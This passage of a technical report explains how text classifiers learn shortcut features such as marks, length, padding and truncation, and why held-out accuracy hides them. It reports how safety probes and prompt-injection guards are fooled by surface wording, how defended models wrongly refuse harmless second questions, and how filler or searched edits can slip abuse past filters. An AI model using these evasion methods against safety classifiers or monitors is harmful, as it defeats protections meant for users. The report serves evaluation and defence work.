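The two percentages in each row are for different models. The figures for CoLA are hard to interpret, because a misplaced comma can make a sentence unacceptable to a human reader too. On the other two datasets, most single marks should not change the correct label, but they can still change a classifier's prediction even when every word is intact.

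That still doesn't make the marks shortcut features, because with 958 attempts per text, even a rare accident has many chances to occur. If each attempt independently had a one in 1,500 chance of success, at least one would succeed for 47% of the texts. The attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows that predictions can change for many texts even if each mark rarely has an effect.

Wang, Du and colleagues used a separate program to choose one candidate without trying it on the target, and this changed between 8% and 15% of the predictions on QQP and WANLI. They also point out that a mark inserted early in a text shifts every later token by one position. The mark can also change how the words around it relate to each other, so it may affect the prediction without being evidence for either class.

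A cleaner experiment is to choose the symbol and its position before looking at any predictions. The experimenter adds the symbol in the same place, such as the end, to many texts of both classes and measures the average shift in log-odds for each class. Repeating this with a few dozen other symbols shows how much any added mark shifts the prediction at that place. If one symbol shifts both classes towards the same label, and clearly more than the others do, the classifier treats it as evidence for that label.

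When BERT is tested, the symbol needs a space on each side. Otherwise, if the symbol is not in its vocabulary, the tokenizer will replace both the symbol and the attached word with the unknown token. RoBERTa's tokens depend on spacing, so the test should copy the spacing found in the training data.

A few edits to the film review would mostly settle why the apostrophe changed the prediction. If "witho-ut" and "withoxut" also turn the prediction positive, and an apostrophe between "without" and "intent" does not, the apostrophe mattered only because it broke the word.

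## How padding and length change a prediction

Fifty tildes make a review fifty tokens longer, which can change a prediction even if the tilde itself favours neither label.

Padding tokens added by software, filler added by a writer, and the length of the text are easy to confuse. A classifier can learn to associate length with a label even when the text contains no padding or filler.

### How filler dilutes the evidence

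A simple classifier might give each token a score, average the scores and add a fixed bias of +0.3, predicting "positive" if the total is above zero. A review of 20 tokens with an average score of −0.5 gets a total of −0.2, so the label is negative. The table shows the effect of adding 30 symbols to the review.

| Added symbols | Sum of scores | Tokens | Average | Average plus bias | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
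| None | −10 | 20 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Negative |
| 30 that score 0 | −10 | 50 | −0.2 | +0.1 | Positive |
| 30 that score +0.4 | +2 | 50 | +0.04 | +0.34 | Positive |

The neutral symbols add no evidence, but they spread the existing evidence over more tokens, and fourteen of them would be enough for the bias to outweigh it. They can change a label only because of the bias, and only to the label it favours, so a positive review would stay positive however many the writer added.

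The symbols that score +0.4 also carry label information. Thirty of them make the average positive, which would change the label even without the bias, though six are enough with it.

Naive Bayes adds scores instead of averaging them, so neutral symbols don't affect it, but some transformer classifiers do end with an average. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, average the final vectors of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and pass the result to a linear output layer. Because the layer is linear, scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the vectors' scores, so this last step works like the example. However, the vectors come from several layers of self-attention, which doesn't weight all tokens equally.

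### Why attention does not simply average

An attention head gives every token a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights. Suppose "dull" has a raw score of 4 and the other 19 tokens in a review each have a score of 0. Since *e*⁴ is about 54.6, "dull" gets 54.6/(54.6 + 19), or 74%, of the weight. Adding 30 symbols with a raw score of 0 reduces this to 53%. In a plain average, the weight of "dull" would fall from 5% to 2%, a much larger relative drop.

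The number of added symbols isn't enough to predict their effect on a transformer, because the effect also depends on how much attention they receive. "Dull" keeps almost all of its weight if the symbols' raw score is −4, but only 3% if it is +4. The symbols' vectors also take in information from the words around them, so evidence of "dull" may be available to later layers at those positions too.

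The position of the filler also matters. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, the ModernBERT-based model that chooses between named answers. They placed short machine-written texts with known labels at different points in documents of about 1,800 tokens, otherwise filled with unrelated office notices. The released version of Laya chose the right answer 60% of the time when the labelled text came first, but only 38% of the time when 100 tokens of notices preceded it. A classifier that averaged token scores would have done about equally well in both cases, because the number of tokens read was the same.

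Fine-tuning Laya on long documents helped, but the benefit depended on the filler. Khan and T compared this version with one fine-tuned on short texts, using only cases where the labelled text was inside the window. The long-document version was 28 percentage points more accurate when the filler was office notices, the kind used in training, 13 points more accurate with encyclopedia-style sentences, and no more accurate with texts from other tasks. A writer who uses an unfamiliar kind of filler may therefore avoid much of this protection.

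A small amount of filler may not change a prediction. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect spam text messages, with 98.75% accuracy on held-out messages. They then took a small set of spam messages, replaced some letters, added white space and appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The spam probability hardly moved in most of the messages they show, and none went from spam to legitimate. The classifier missed one message in its original form but recognised it as spam after they replaced some letters.

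These edits were mild, though. The phrase adds about five tokens, and the researchers did not search for filler that lowers the spam probability. The tokeniser reduces repeated spaces to one, so any extra spaces between words never reached the model. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that every odd edit will get past a spam filter, but it didn't test stronger edits, such as adding fifty copies of a symbol chosen to lower the spam probability.

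### Filler that pushes words out of the window

Truncation can remove the decisive words if enough filler comes before them. If a writer puts 510 tokens of harmless text before an insult, that text and the two markers fill BERT's window. A BERT toxicity filter then receives only the harmless part, while a human reader can scroll down to the insult. The writer doesn't need to have access to the model or to find a symbol that favours a label.

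Khan and T found that the released version of Laya was right 26.4% of the time when the labelled text lay entirely beyond the 512-token window or one of the larger windows they tried. Random guessing would have scored 27.0%, and always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 35.6%.

Laya's confidence averaged 0.57 whether or not the model had read the labelled text, so it didn't indicate when that text had been missed. The software reports every truncation, even when only filler was lost, so these reports don't identify which answers are unreliable.

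A larger window helps only if the model can find the relevant text inside it. Enlarging the window from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 6 points for the released version and by 22 points for the version fine-tuned on long documents. Scanning each document in windows of 312 tokens worked better for the released version, raising its accuracy by 12 points over the default, but it required running the model six to eleven times per document.

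Truncation does much less harm when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) compares long-input Longformer models trained and tested on policy texts cut at 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Changing the limit made no significant difference, which suggests that the opening of such a text often reveals its topic. This supports truncating ordinary documents, but an attacker can choose what goes at the beginning.

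### Length as a feature

Filler can also change a prediction because the classifier has learned to use length itself. Using length is sometimes reasonable. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) notes that length is informative for detecting deception and identifying authors, but can also reflect the shortcuts annotators take. The long neutral hypotheses in SNLI reflect such shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava found a related pattern in MultiNLI, where hypotheses more than 1.5 times as long as their premises tend to be neutral.

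In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) encountered the problem in insurance, where files on very costly claims differ in length from files on ordinary ones. They reproduced it with public data by filtering Yelp reviews so that the negative ones in the training set were longer than the positive ones. They varied how much the two classes overlapped in length and fine-tuned RoBERTa on each version. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on all test reviews, on those whose lengths followed the training pattern, and on those whose lengths reversed it.

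| Overlap in length | All test reviews | Training pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (unfiltered) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

With no overlap, length predicted the label perfectly in training, so the classifier didn't need to learn anything about sentiment, as with the dates planted in every text of one class. The middle rows are closer to what a real dataset might contain. At 50% overlap, reviews of 90 to 230 tokens could have either label, but the classifier still did worse than guessing on reviews with the reversed pattern. Each figure comes from a single training run, though the second dataset, of Amazon reviews, gave similar results.

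Length is easy to learn partly because pretrained models already represent it. When Baillargeon and Lamontagne froze RoBERTa's pretrained layers and trained only the output layers on the reviews with no overlap, accuracy was 98% on the training pattern and 51% on the reversed one. Classifiers that average token vectors can also use the size of the average vector, which tends to shrink as a text gets longer.

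Grunenwald and colleagues used this kind of classifier to tell romances from thrillers by their plot descriptions. They chose the training texts so that most long descriptions were romances and most short ones were thrillers. In one half of the data, 70% of the texts followed this pattern, and in the other half, 90% did. The classifier's accuracy was 79.4% on new descriptions with the same pattern but 20.9% on short romances and long thrillers.

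The size of that drop probably depends on errors in the training labels. In separate tests, the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. Accuracy on the reversed descriptions was about 54% with clean labels and 20% when a fifth of the labels were wrong, so the 20.9% figure appears to come from the noisier setting. Wrong labels make a text's content a less reliable guide, while the selection keeps length as useful as before. The accuracy of a news-topic classifier trained with a similar link between length and label fell only from 92.6% to 75.6%, perhaps because a few words are often enough to identify a topic.

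Outside such experiments, it is harder to show that length causes a classifier's errors. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on an Urdu news dataset in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. On a second dataset, where both fake and real articles averaged 160 to 170 words, the classifier labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although only half of them were. This result is consistent with the classifier treating long articles as fake.

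Two other results make the explanation less certain. When Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to at most 50 words and retrained the model, its F1 on held-out articles fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The small drop suggests that the classifier had other clues, although the cap didn't completely remove the difference in length. In the second result, a classifier trained on one English dataset gave nearly every article in another the same label. It read only the first 256 tokens of each article, so most articles of both kinds would have had the same length after truncation. The two datasets in each pair also came from different publishers, so a difference in style or topic could have caused the same failure.

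A language model can also learn a link between length and label from the examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, this bias became stronger with more examples and larger differences in length. On one inference dataset, a difference of three tokens between the classes was enough to produce it.

### When only the padded width changes

A prediction can change even if the text and the model's weights stay the same. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested whether a classifier gives the same answer when the software running it handles a text differently. All three also worked on the comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers described earlier.

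The researchers trained 180 classifiers from scratch, using four designs (two based on BERT and two on GPT-2), three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds. To test the effect of padding, they changed only the *padded width*, the number of positions each text occupies after padding. They set it to either a fixed maximum or the length of the longest text in the batch. The other texts in the batch stayed the same, and the mask correctly blocked the padding tokens in every model.

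Changing the padded width changed about 10% of labels on average, more than any other setting tested, once 22 models that barely beat guessing were excluded. All of these label changes came from the GPT-2 designs. The table also includes fine-tuned pretrained models.

| Classifier | Padding added on the | Position method | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT designs, trained from scratch | Right | One learned vector per position | 0 of 176,778 |
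| GPT-2 designs, trained from scratch | Left | One learned vector per position | 35,591 of 176,778 (20.1%) |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Left | One learned vector per position | 11,780 of 29,463 (40.0%) |
| Pretrained ModernBERT | Right | Rotary | 0 of 29,463 |
| Pretrained Qwen3 | Left | Rotary | 0 of 29,463 |

The cause is the position the software assigns to each real token. Suppose a text has L real tokens and is padded to a width of T. If the padding goes on the right, the real tokens occupy positions 0 to L − 1, whatever the width. If it goes on the left, they occupy positions T − L to T − 1. With left padding, the tokens of a 20-token text therefore occupy positions 12 to 31 at a width of 32, and 492 to 511 at a width of 512.

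GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. With left padding, the input for token i, counting from 0, is

e(i) + p(T − L + i),

where e is the token's embedding and p the position vector. When the width grows from 32 to 512, the first token gets p(492) instead of p(12), and every other token gets a different vector too. The mask stops the model from attending to the padding tokens, but it doesn't move the real tokens back. A correct mask is therefore not enough to protect a left-padded classifier of this type.

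Qwen3 also has its padding on the left, but it uses rotary positions, which affect attention only through the distance between two tokens. If extra padding moves the tokens at positions i and j by s, the distance between them is still (j + s) − (i + s) = j − i, so the prediction stays the same apart from rounding.

Padding also changed GPT-2 predictions that weren't borderline. In tasks with more than two labels, the padded width changed 312 of 74,745 predictions even where the two highest logits were at least 4 apart. Reducing numerical precision changed no labels with a gap that large. The effect was smaller in large batches, which are more likely to contain a text close to the maximum length. In one test of GPT-2 classifiers, the share of changed labels fell from 9.9% with 8 texts per batch to 1.6% with 256.

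This instability differs from a shortcut feature because it can occur even if the classifier doesn't associate padding with any label. If the software pads each batch to its longest text, an attacker who gets a long text into the same batch as another person's could still add padding to that person's text and possibly change its label. Kasa and colleagues studied reliability and did not test such an attack.

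### Fixing the positions

The remedy is to number the real tokens from 0 to L − 1 wherever the padding is, and to use the same numbering in training. Kasa and colleagues trained GPT-2 classifiers this way and found no changed labels in 25,986 comparisons. When they restored the old numbering in the same models, 5,769 labels changed, which confirmed that the numbering was the cause and that the test could detect it. For the two GPT-2 designs, average accuracy was less than half a percentage point away from that of models trained and run with the old numbering.

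Changing the numbering only after training is risky. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, it reduced the number of changed labels from 11,780 to one, but five of the fifteen models then predicted the same class for every text, so the padded width could not affect their labels. Among the models trained from scratch, the mismatch with training lowered accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points.

The researchers therefore recommend checking that any such repair stops the label changes, that the predictions remain accurate and varied, and that a model known to be vulnerable still fails the test. The matched numbering passed all three checks. It also made classification two to two and a half times as fast in their set-up, because the software no longer had to pad every text to the same fixed width.

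### When padding tokens enter the computation

If the mask is missing or wrong, the model treats padding tokens as text. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) imitated this mistake in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and marked them as real in the mask.

They then compared the models' internal activations with and without the padding, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They averaged it over all layers and 128 prompts. Similarity fell most in the two Llama 2 models and in the two smaller Qwen models, which each have under 2 billion parameters. It fell less in the newer Llama models and the Gemma models.

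A shift in activations doesn't measure how many labels a classifier would get wrong, and these models were generating text. But one example resembles classification because the model had to choose from fixed answers. Llama 3.1 was asked which of two people was uncomfortable using a phone. It chose the grandfather without padding, "can't be determined" after one or two padding tokens, and the grandson after sixteen, though it was one of the models whose activations changed less.

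Padding tokens can also affect the result after the attention layers, even if the mask works there. A classifier that averages the final vectors may include those at the padded positions, which dilutes the evidence from the actual text. When Kasa and colleagues moved the padding from one side to the other in a GPT-2 classifier that made this mistake, 28 of 64 labels changed. Other classifiers read their result from a fixed position, which may hold a padding token instead of the intended one. To fix these faults, the software has to use the mask when it computes the average or selects the final vector, because correcting the position numbers alone fixes neither.

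## Why high held-out accuracy does not reveal the weakness

A row of tildes can mislead a classifier that has excellent test results. Developers mostly judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, which a shortcut feature often leaves unchanged or raises slightly.

### A random split copies the artefact

Suppose 1% of the reviews in a collection contain a vertical bar, and 95% of those are positive. A developer sets aside 10,000 reviews at random for testing. About 100 of them will contain a bar, and about 95 of those will be positive, because the bars were already in the reviews before the split. A classifier that labels every review with a bar as positive will classify about 95 of the 100 correctly.

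Haroon makes the same point about article length: an 80/20 split into training and test data does not penalise a shortcut that is equally common in both parts. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) gives an example from medical imaging. A classifier that read only file properties, and no pixels, predicted pneumonia with 99.2% balanced accuracy in cross-validation but 49.6% on the dataset's official test set, which is no better than guessing.

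A random split can also put the same text in both the training and test sets. Verma found that after an ordinary split of the ISOT fake-news corpus, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered the F1 score by only 0.7 points, so the classifier performed almost as well on unfamiliar articles from the same publishers.

### A rare feature hardly changes the average

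Held-out accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on texts with a feature and on texts without it:

accuracy = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀,

where q is the share of test texts with the feature, a₁ the accuracy on those texts and a₀ the accuracy on the rest. If the classifier is 90% accurate on reviews without a bar, the result is 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 90%, or 90.05%.

A classifier that ignores the bar and is right 90% of the time on all reviews scores 90.00%. On 10,000 test reviews, the two classifiers differ by five correct answers, or 0.05 points. Drawing a different random test set of that size would typically shift either score by about 0.3 points, six times as much, so a developer can't tell from the score which classifier they have.

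Separate figures for each label don't help much either. The table shows the expected results if half the reviews are positive.

| Test reviews | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with a bar | 95 | 95 | 100% |
| Positive, without a bar | 4,905 | 4,415 | 90% |
| Negative, with a bar | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Negative, without a bar | 4,995 | 4,495 | 90% |

Accuracy on all the negative reviews is 89.9%. The only evidence of the weakness is five of the 995 mistakes, and a developer who reads 100 of the mistakes at random has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

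A symbol that correlates with a label by chance, and only in the training data, lowers held-out accuracy very little. If it occurs in 5 of 10,000 test texts and the classifier labels half of those correctly instead of 90%, accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points.

### An attacker chooses how common the feature is

The weight q depends on which texts someone happened to collect. If the writers of negative reviews all add a bar, every negative review falls into the group that the classifier always gets wrong. Accuracy on negative reviews then falls from 89.9% to zero, and overall accuracy falls to about 45%.

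If a share f of the negative reviews contains a bar, accuracy on them is 90% × (1 − f). In the test set f is 0.1%, but an attacker can raise it as high as 100%. A larger test set from the same source would measure accuracy at f = 0.1% more precisely, but would not help predict what an attacker will do. The same limit applies to very low failure rates on random texts, such as the one researchers reached with a classifier that detects injuries in fiction.

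Verma states formally that the error rate on a benchmark equals the error rate in use only if the two sets of texts have nearly the same distribution. Only different data or a different way of testing can remove the difference, not a larger model or dataset.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A stricter test keeps an entire dataset out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this *leave-one-dataset-out* test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are written to make a language model break its rules or ignore its operator's instructions. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for scoring, which left 17. The main classifier was a logistic regression that took the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as input.

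In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the classifier's AUC was 0.996. AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training only on the others, the pooled AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

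Some of that drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, because the scores need not be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell within single datasets. One dataset contains only harmless office emails from the company Enron. A classifier trained partly on Enron emails labelled 99.2% of new ones correctly. One trained without them labelled 82.6% correctly, so it flagged about one harmless email in six. Across the six datasets with their own test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points.

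Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of them is enough to determine the label. Recognising the dataset is also easy, since a separate classifier correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a substantial share of both classes.

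To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature has a weight in the classifier. Its *retention* is

r = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight when dataset i is left out) / (weight with all datasets).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.8 without one dataset and 0.06 without another. Its retention is 0.06/2.0, or 0.03, so nearly all its weight depends on the second dataset. One of the features in the study had a retention this low. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, Fomin's threshold for a shortcut. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. At 0.3 the count would be 7, and at 0.7 it would be 28.

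Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying much the same information, as happened when Verma deleted a thousand words from the ISOT classifier. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the drop. Some of the drop may occur because a dataset contains kinds of attack found in no other, which would be harder to detect even for a classifier without shortcuts. The experiment is strong evidence that cross-validation overestimates accuracy on new sources, but weaker evidence of the cause.

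### Word counts that pass the same test

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied similar classifiers, called probes because they read a language model's internal activations. In each experiment they combined one dataset of harmful requests with one of harmless requests and kept 20% of the texts for testing. The probes were right more than 98% of the time.

They then gave the same task to naive Bayes classifiers that counted only single words or short word sequences. These classifiers' accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Two classifiers can get similar scores for different reasons, so this doesn't prove that the probes relied on words. But passing a test that a word counter can also pass is poor evidence that a probe recognises harmful intent. Verma's ISOT results should be read with the same caution, since a linear classifier trained on only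 543 articles, 2% of the training set, already had an F1 of 0.933.

For a more direct check, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests while keeping their wording and structure as close as possible, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned requests as harmless, depending on the model and the data, and still flagged the rest as malicious.

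When GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests from two of the datasets, accuracy on them rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The requests were already harmless before the rephrasing, so their original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The experiment can't show which part of the phrasing mattered, because rephrasing changes vocabulary, sentence structure and style together. Vocabulary probably played some part, since the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

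The language models themselves did much better when the researchers asked them whether a request was safe, with accuracies of 96.5% to 100%. The models had no training on these pairs of datasets, so they can't have learned which dataset goes with which label. But the researchers report this result only for the original requests, not for the cleaned ones that misled the probes.

### Harmless prompts that defences reject

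A prompt injection attack places instructions for a language model in the text it has to process. Some developers defend against this by fine-tuning the model to ignore such instructions, and others screen the model's input with a separate classifier, called a prompt guard. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how both kinds of defence treat harmless inputs. The fine-tuned models had looked reliable because they had high rejection rates on standard attack benchmarks.

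In one experiment, each prompt asked the model to answer two unrelated multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. StruQ and SecAlign are two defensive fine-tuning methods.

| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6% | 90% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 4% | 34% |
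| Mistral, StruQ | 2% | 62% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1% | 90% |

Without a defence, Llama 3 refused 4% of the questions that came second and Mistral refused 2%. The Llama figures need some caution because the template put the second question in a separate input field. StruQ trains models to give such fields less authority than the instructions, so leaving that question unanswered is partly intended. But the Mistral template put both questions in the same field, and the difference was about as large. The researchers paired the questions at random, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned that text late in a prompt is likely to be an attack.

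Li and colleagues tested the prompt guards on 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, and then on the same prompts with those words removed. Removing the words reduced false alarms by 30 percentage points for one guard, by 8 to 11 for three others, and by 1 for the last, which flagged 87% of the prompts even without them. The abstract reports a larger effect, an increase of up to 50% from a single token, but that figure comes from comparing two different sets of prompts, one of which has three such words in each prompt. Comparing the same prompts with and without the words gives better evidence, and it still shows a substantial effect in most of the guards.

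A benchmark of obvious attacks and ordinary requests would not reveal these faults, because position and vocabulary separate the two classes well. The faults appeared only with harmless prompts that superficially resembled attacks.

### When a shortcut does no harm

If a classifier will only process texts like those in its test set, held-out accuracy is the right measure and the vertical bar helps slightly. For example, an archive might label a random 10,000 of its 100,000 old reviews by hand and use a classifier for the rest. The random sample represents the remaining reviews well, and nobody can add a bar to them because they are already written. The bar improves accuracy as long as more than 90% of the reviews that contain it are positive.

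A new web template or a second supplier of texts could accidentally change how a feature relates to the label. If the feature is a rare symbol, this does little harm to average accuracy. If bars remained equally common but lost their connection with the label, the classifier would get about half of the reviews containing them right, and its accuracy would fall from 90.05% to 89.6%. Such a change in a common feature can do far more harm, as RoBERTa's errors on reviews with a reversed length pattern showed.

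The argument fails if some writers, such as spammers or people trying to get abuse past a toxicity filter, can gain from a wrong label. They can try different symbols until one works and then use it in every message. The other incoming texts may stay the same, so a developer who monitors average accuracy could miss an attack that involves only a small share of texts.

Even with a stable source and no attacker, the errors may always affect the same people. The classifier misclassifies every negative review with a bar, and if the bar comes from one group's software or writing habits, that group gets worse results than everyone else. The risk is more serious in toxicity classifiers that treat the mention of a religion or an ethnic group as a sign of abuse.

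A shortcut matters if someone uses a classifier's score as evidence of an ability. An F1 of 0.99 on ISOT accurately describes how well a classifier sorts ISOT articles, but it isn't evidence that the classifier can tell true news from false, because recognising the publisher is enough to get the same score.

### What other test sets reveal

Several alternatives to a random split are common, and they expose different faults. The table applies them to the two classifiers from the earlier example, assuming both remain 90% accurate on reviews without a bar.

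| Test | Accuracy if the classifier ignores the bar | Accuracy if it labels every review with a bar positive |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90.0% | 90.05% |
| Later reviews from the same source | 90.0% | 90.05% |
| Another source, without bars | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Another source, with bars in 1% of reviews, unrelated to the label | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Worst group (negative reviews with a bar) | 90.0% | 0% |
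| Negative reviews after adding a bar | 90.0% | 0% |

Testing on later texts helps only if the artefact changes over time. Verma trained the linear classifier on older ISOT articles and tested it on newer ones. Once the share of fake articles was made equal, the classifier did as well as on a random split. The publishers' house styles had hardly changed in that period.

Splitting the corpus by subject had a much larger effect. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT on some subjects and tested it on others. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects and 0.26 on the test articles, because it labelled almost all of the test articles fake. Part of this drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the test set (12% instead of 46%). After adjustment for this difference, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the linear classifier. DistilBERT had been slightly better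 on a random split, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the model that performed worse on new subjects. Four further training runs gave similar results.

Testing on a different corpus is even harsher. Verma trained three classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of political claims with verdicts from fact-checkers. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". The claims average 18 words and ISOT articles over 400, so differences in length and type of text may explain some of the failure. Results can also depend on which dataset is used for training. Haroon's Urdu classifier was right about half the time when trained on the dataset with longer fake articles and tested on the other, but 77% of the time when the two were swapped.

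Testing on data from another source is therefore a good way to detect reliance on features that run through much of a dataset, such as publisher style or length. It is nearly useless for a rare symbol, which barely affects average accuracy on the new data either. Fomin also warns that a classifier can do well on a dataset left out of training and still be vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as negative reviews with a bar, rather than its average over all examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows why it is needed with an example from natural language inference, where a model that associates negation words with contradiction can be accurate on average and still make many mistakes on contradictions without such words. The measure is still a standard way to check whether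 a repair has worked.

The result depends on how the tester defines the groups. The MultiNLI groups in *AGRO* (2022) use only four negation words, "nobody", "nothing", "no" and "never", so a sentence with "not" counts as having no negation. The same paper describes a toxic-comment benchmark with 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of a label and one of eight demographic categories. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) merges the eight categories into one, leaving four groups. A classifier that handles most categories well but one badly can look much better with four groups than with 16.

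Accuracy on small groups is also hard to measure. The test set in the bar example has only five negative reviews with a bar. Measuring accuracy on that group to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 such reviews, and finding them by random sampling would require some 200,000 labelled texts.

Making the texts by editing takes much less work. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a *contrast set* as a sample of texts close to an original, each with its own correct label. A classifier passes only if it labels every text in the set correctly, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. This share falls as the sets get larger. A classifier that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of sets with four texts, so its score should be compared with another classifier's score on the same sets.

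A contrast set can include edits that preserve the correct label and edits that change it. Adding a bar to a negative review preserves the label, so if the prediction changes, the classifier is relying on the bar. Replacing "without intent" with "full of charm" changes the label, so if the prediction stays the same, the classifier has missed something relevant. The cleaned requests that the probes misclassified were edits of the second kind.

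A tester could expose the shortcut in minutes by adding a bar character to each of a hundred negative reviews, but would first have to suspect the bar. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires the same suspicion, because the tester has to define the groups before comparing them.

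## Searching automatically for inputs that change the label

A program can try many edits, including ones a tester might not think of, such as adding a vertical bar, and report those that change the prediction most. Most such programs come from research on attacks, but auditors can run them on their own classifiers to get a list of possible shortcuts.

### Trying every character

The simplest search runs the single-symbol test described earlier on every character in turn. It adds each character to the same few hundred texts, measures for each class the average shift in the gap between the two logits, and ranks the characters by the size of the shift.

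Suppose an auditor tests 2,000 characters by adding each one separately to the end of each of 400 reviews. That takes 800,000 queries, plus 400 for the unaltered reviews. A classifier that processes 1,000 short reviews per second finishes in about 13 minutes. A web service that answers ten queries per second would take 22 hours.

Testing every character on only 20 reviews, then the top 100 characters on all 400, cuts the computation to a tenth but misses weaker effects. If a character's shift varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 400 reviews has a standard error of 0.025. Among 2,000 characters with no real effect, the highest average would be about 0.09 by chance. With 20 reviews, it would be almost 0.4. A vertical bar that shifts the gap by 1.5 stands out in both cases. A character that shifts it by 0.1 stands out only slightly with 400 reviews and not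 at all with 20, though fifty copies of it might change a label.

The averages at the top of the ranking are partly due to luck, because the ranking selects extreme values, so the auditor should measure those characters again on fresh reviews.

The scan covers only one character in one position. Trying every ordered pair of the 2,000 characters would take 1.6 billion queries, or more than 18 days at 1,000 per second. Searching longer strings is impractical without some way to predict which changes are worth trying.

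### Estimating the best change from gradients

With white-box access, a program can estimate the effect of thousands of replacements from one gradient computation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) did this for classifiers that read text one character at a time.

They represent each character as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, in which the entry for the character present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing "d" with "P" changes the "d" entry from 1 to 0 and the "P" entry from 0 to 1. If J is the loss for the correct label, the estimated change in J from replacing character a with character b at position i is

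∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a),

where xᵢ(b) is the entry for b at position i. If the derivative is 1.4 for "P" and 0.3 for "d", the estimate is that the replacement raises the loss by 1.1. The program picks the position and character with the largest difference.

For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, one forward pass (which computes the prediction) and one backward pass (which computes the gradient) give all 14,000 derivatives. Testing each replacement directly would take 13,800 forward passes.

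One change is often not enough to change the label, so HotFlip uses *beam search* to find combinations of changes. At each step, it keeps the most promising partly edited texts, computes new gradients for each, and extends them by one more change. Keeping ten texts through five changes takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Measuring the loss for every possible replacement along the way would instead take about 700,000 forward passes.

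Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one news story switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95%. With beam search, HotFlip produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. When the wrong label needed only 50% confidence, HotFlip changed an average of 4.2% of the characters. The edits lowered human readers' median accuracy only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

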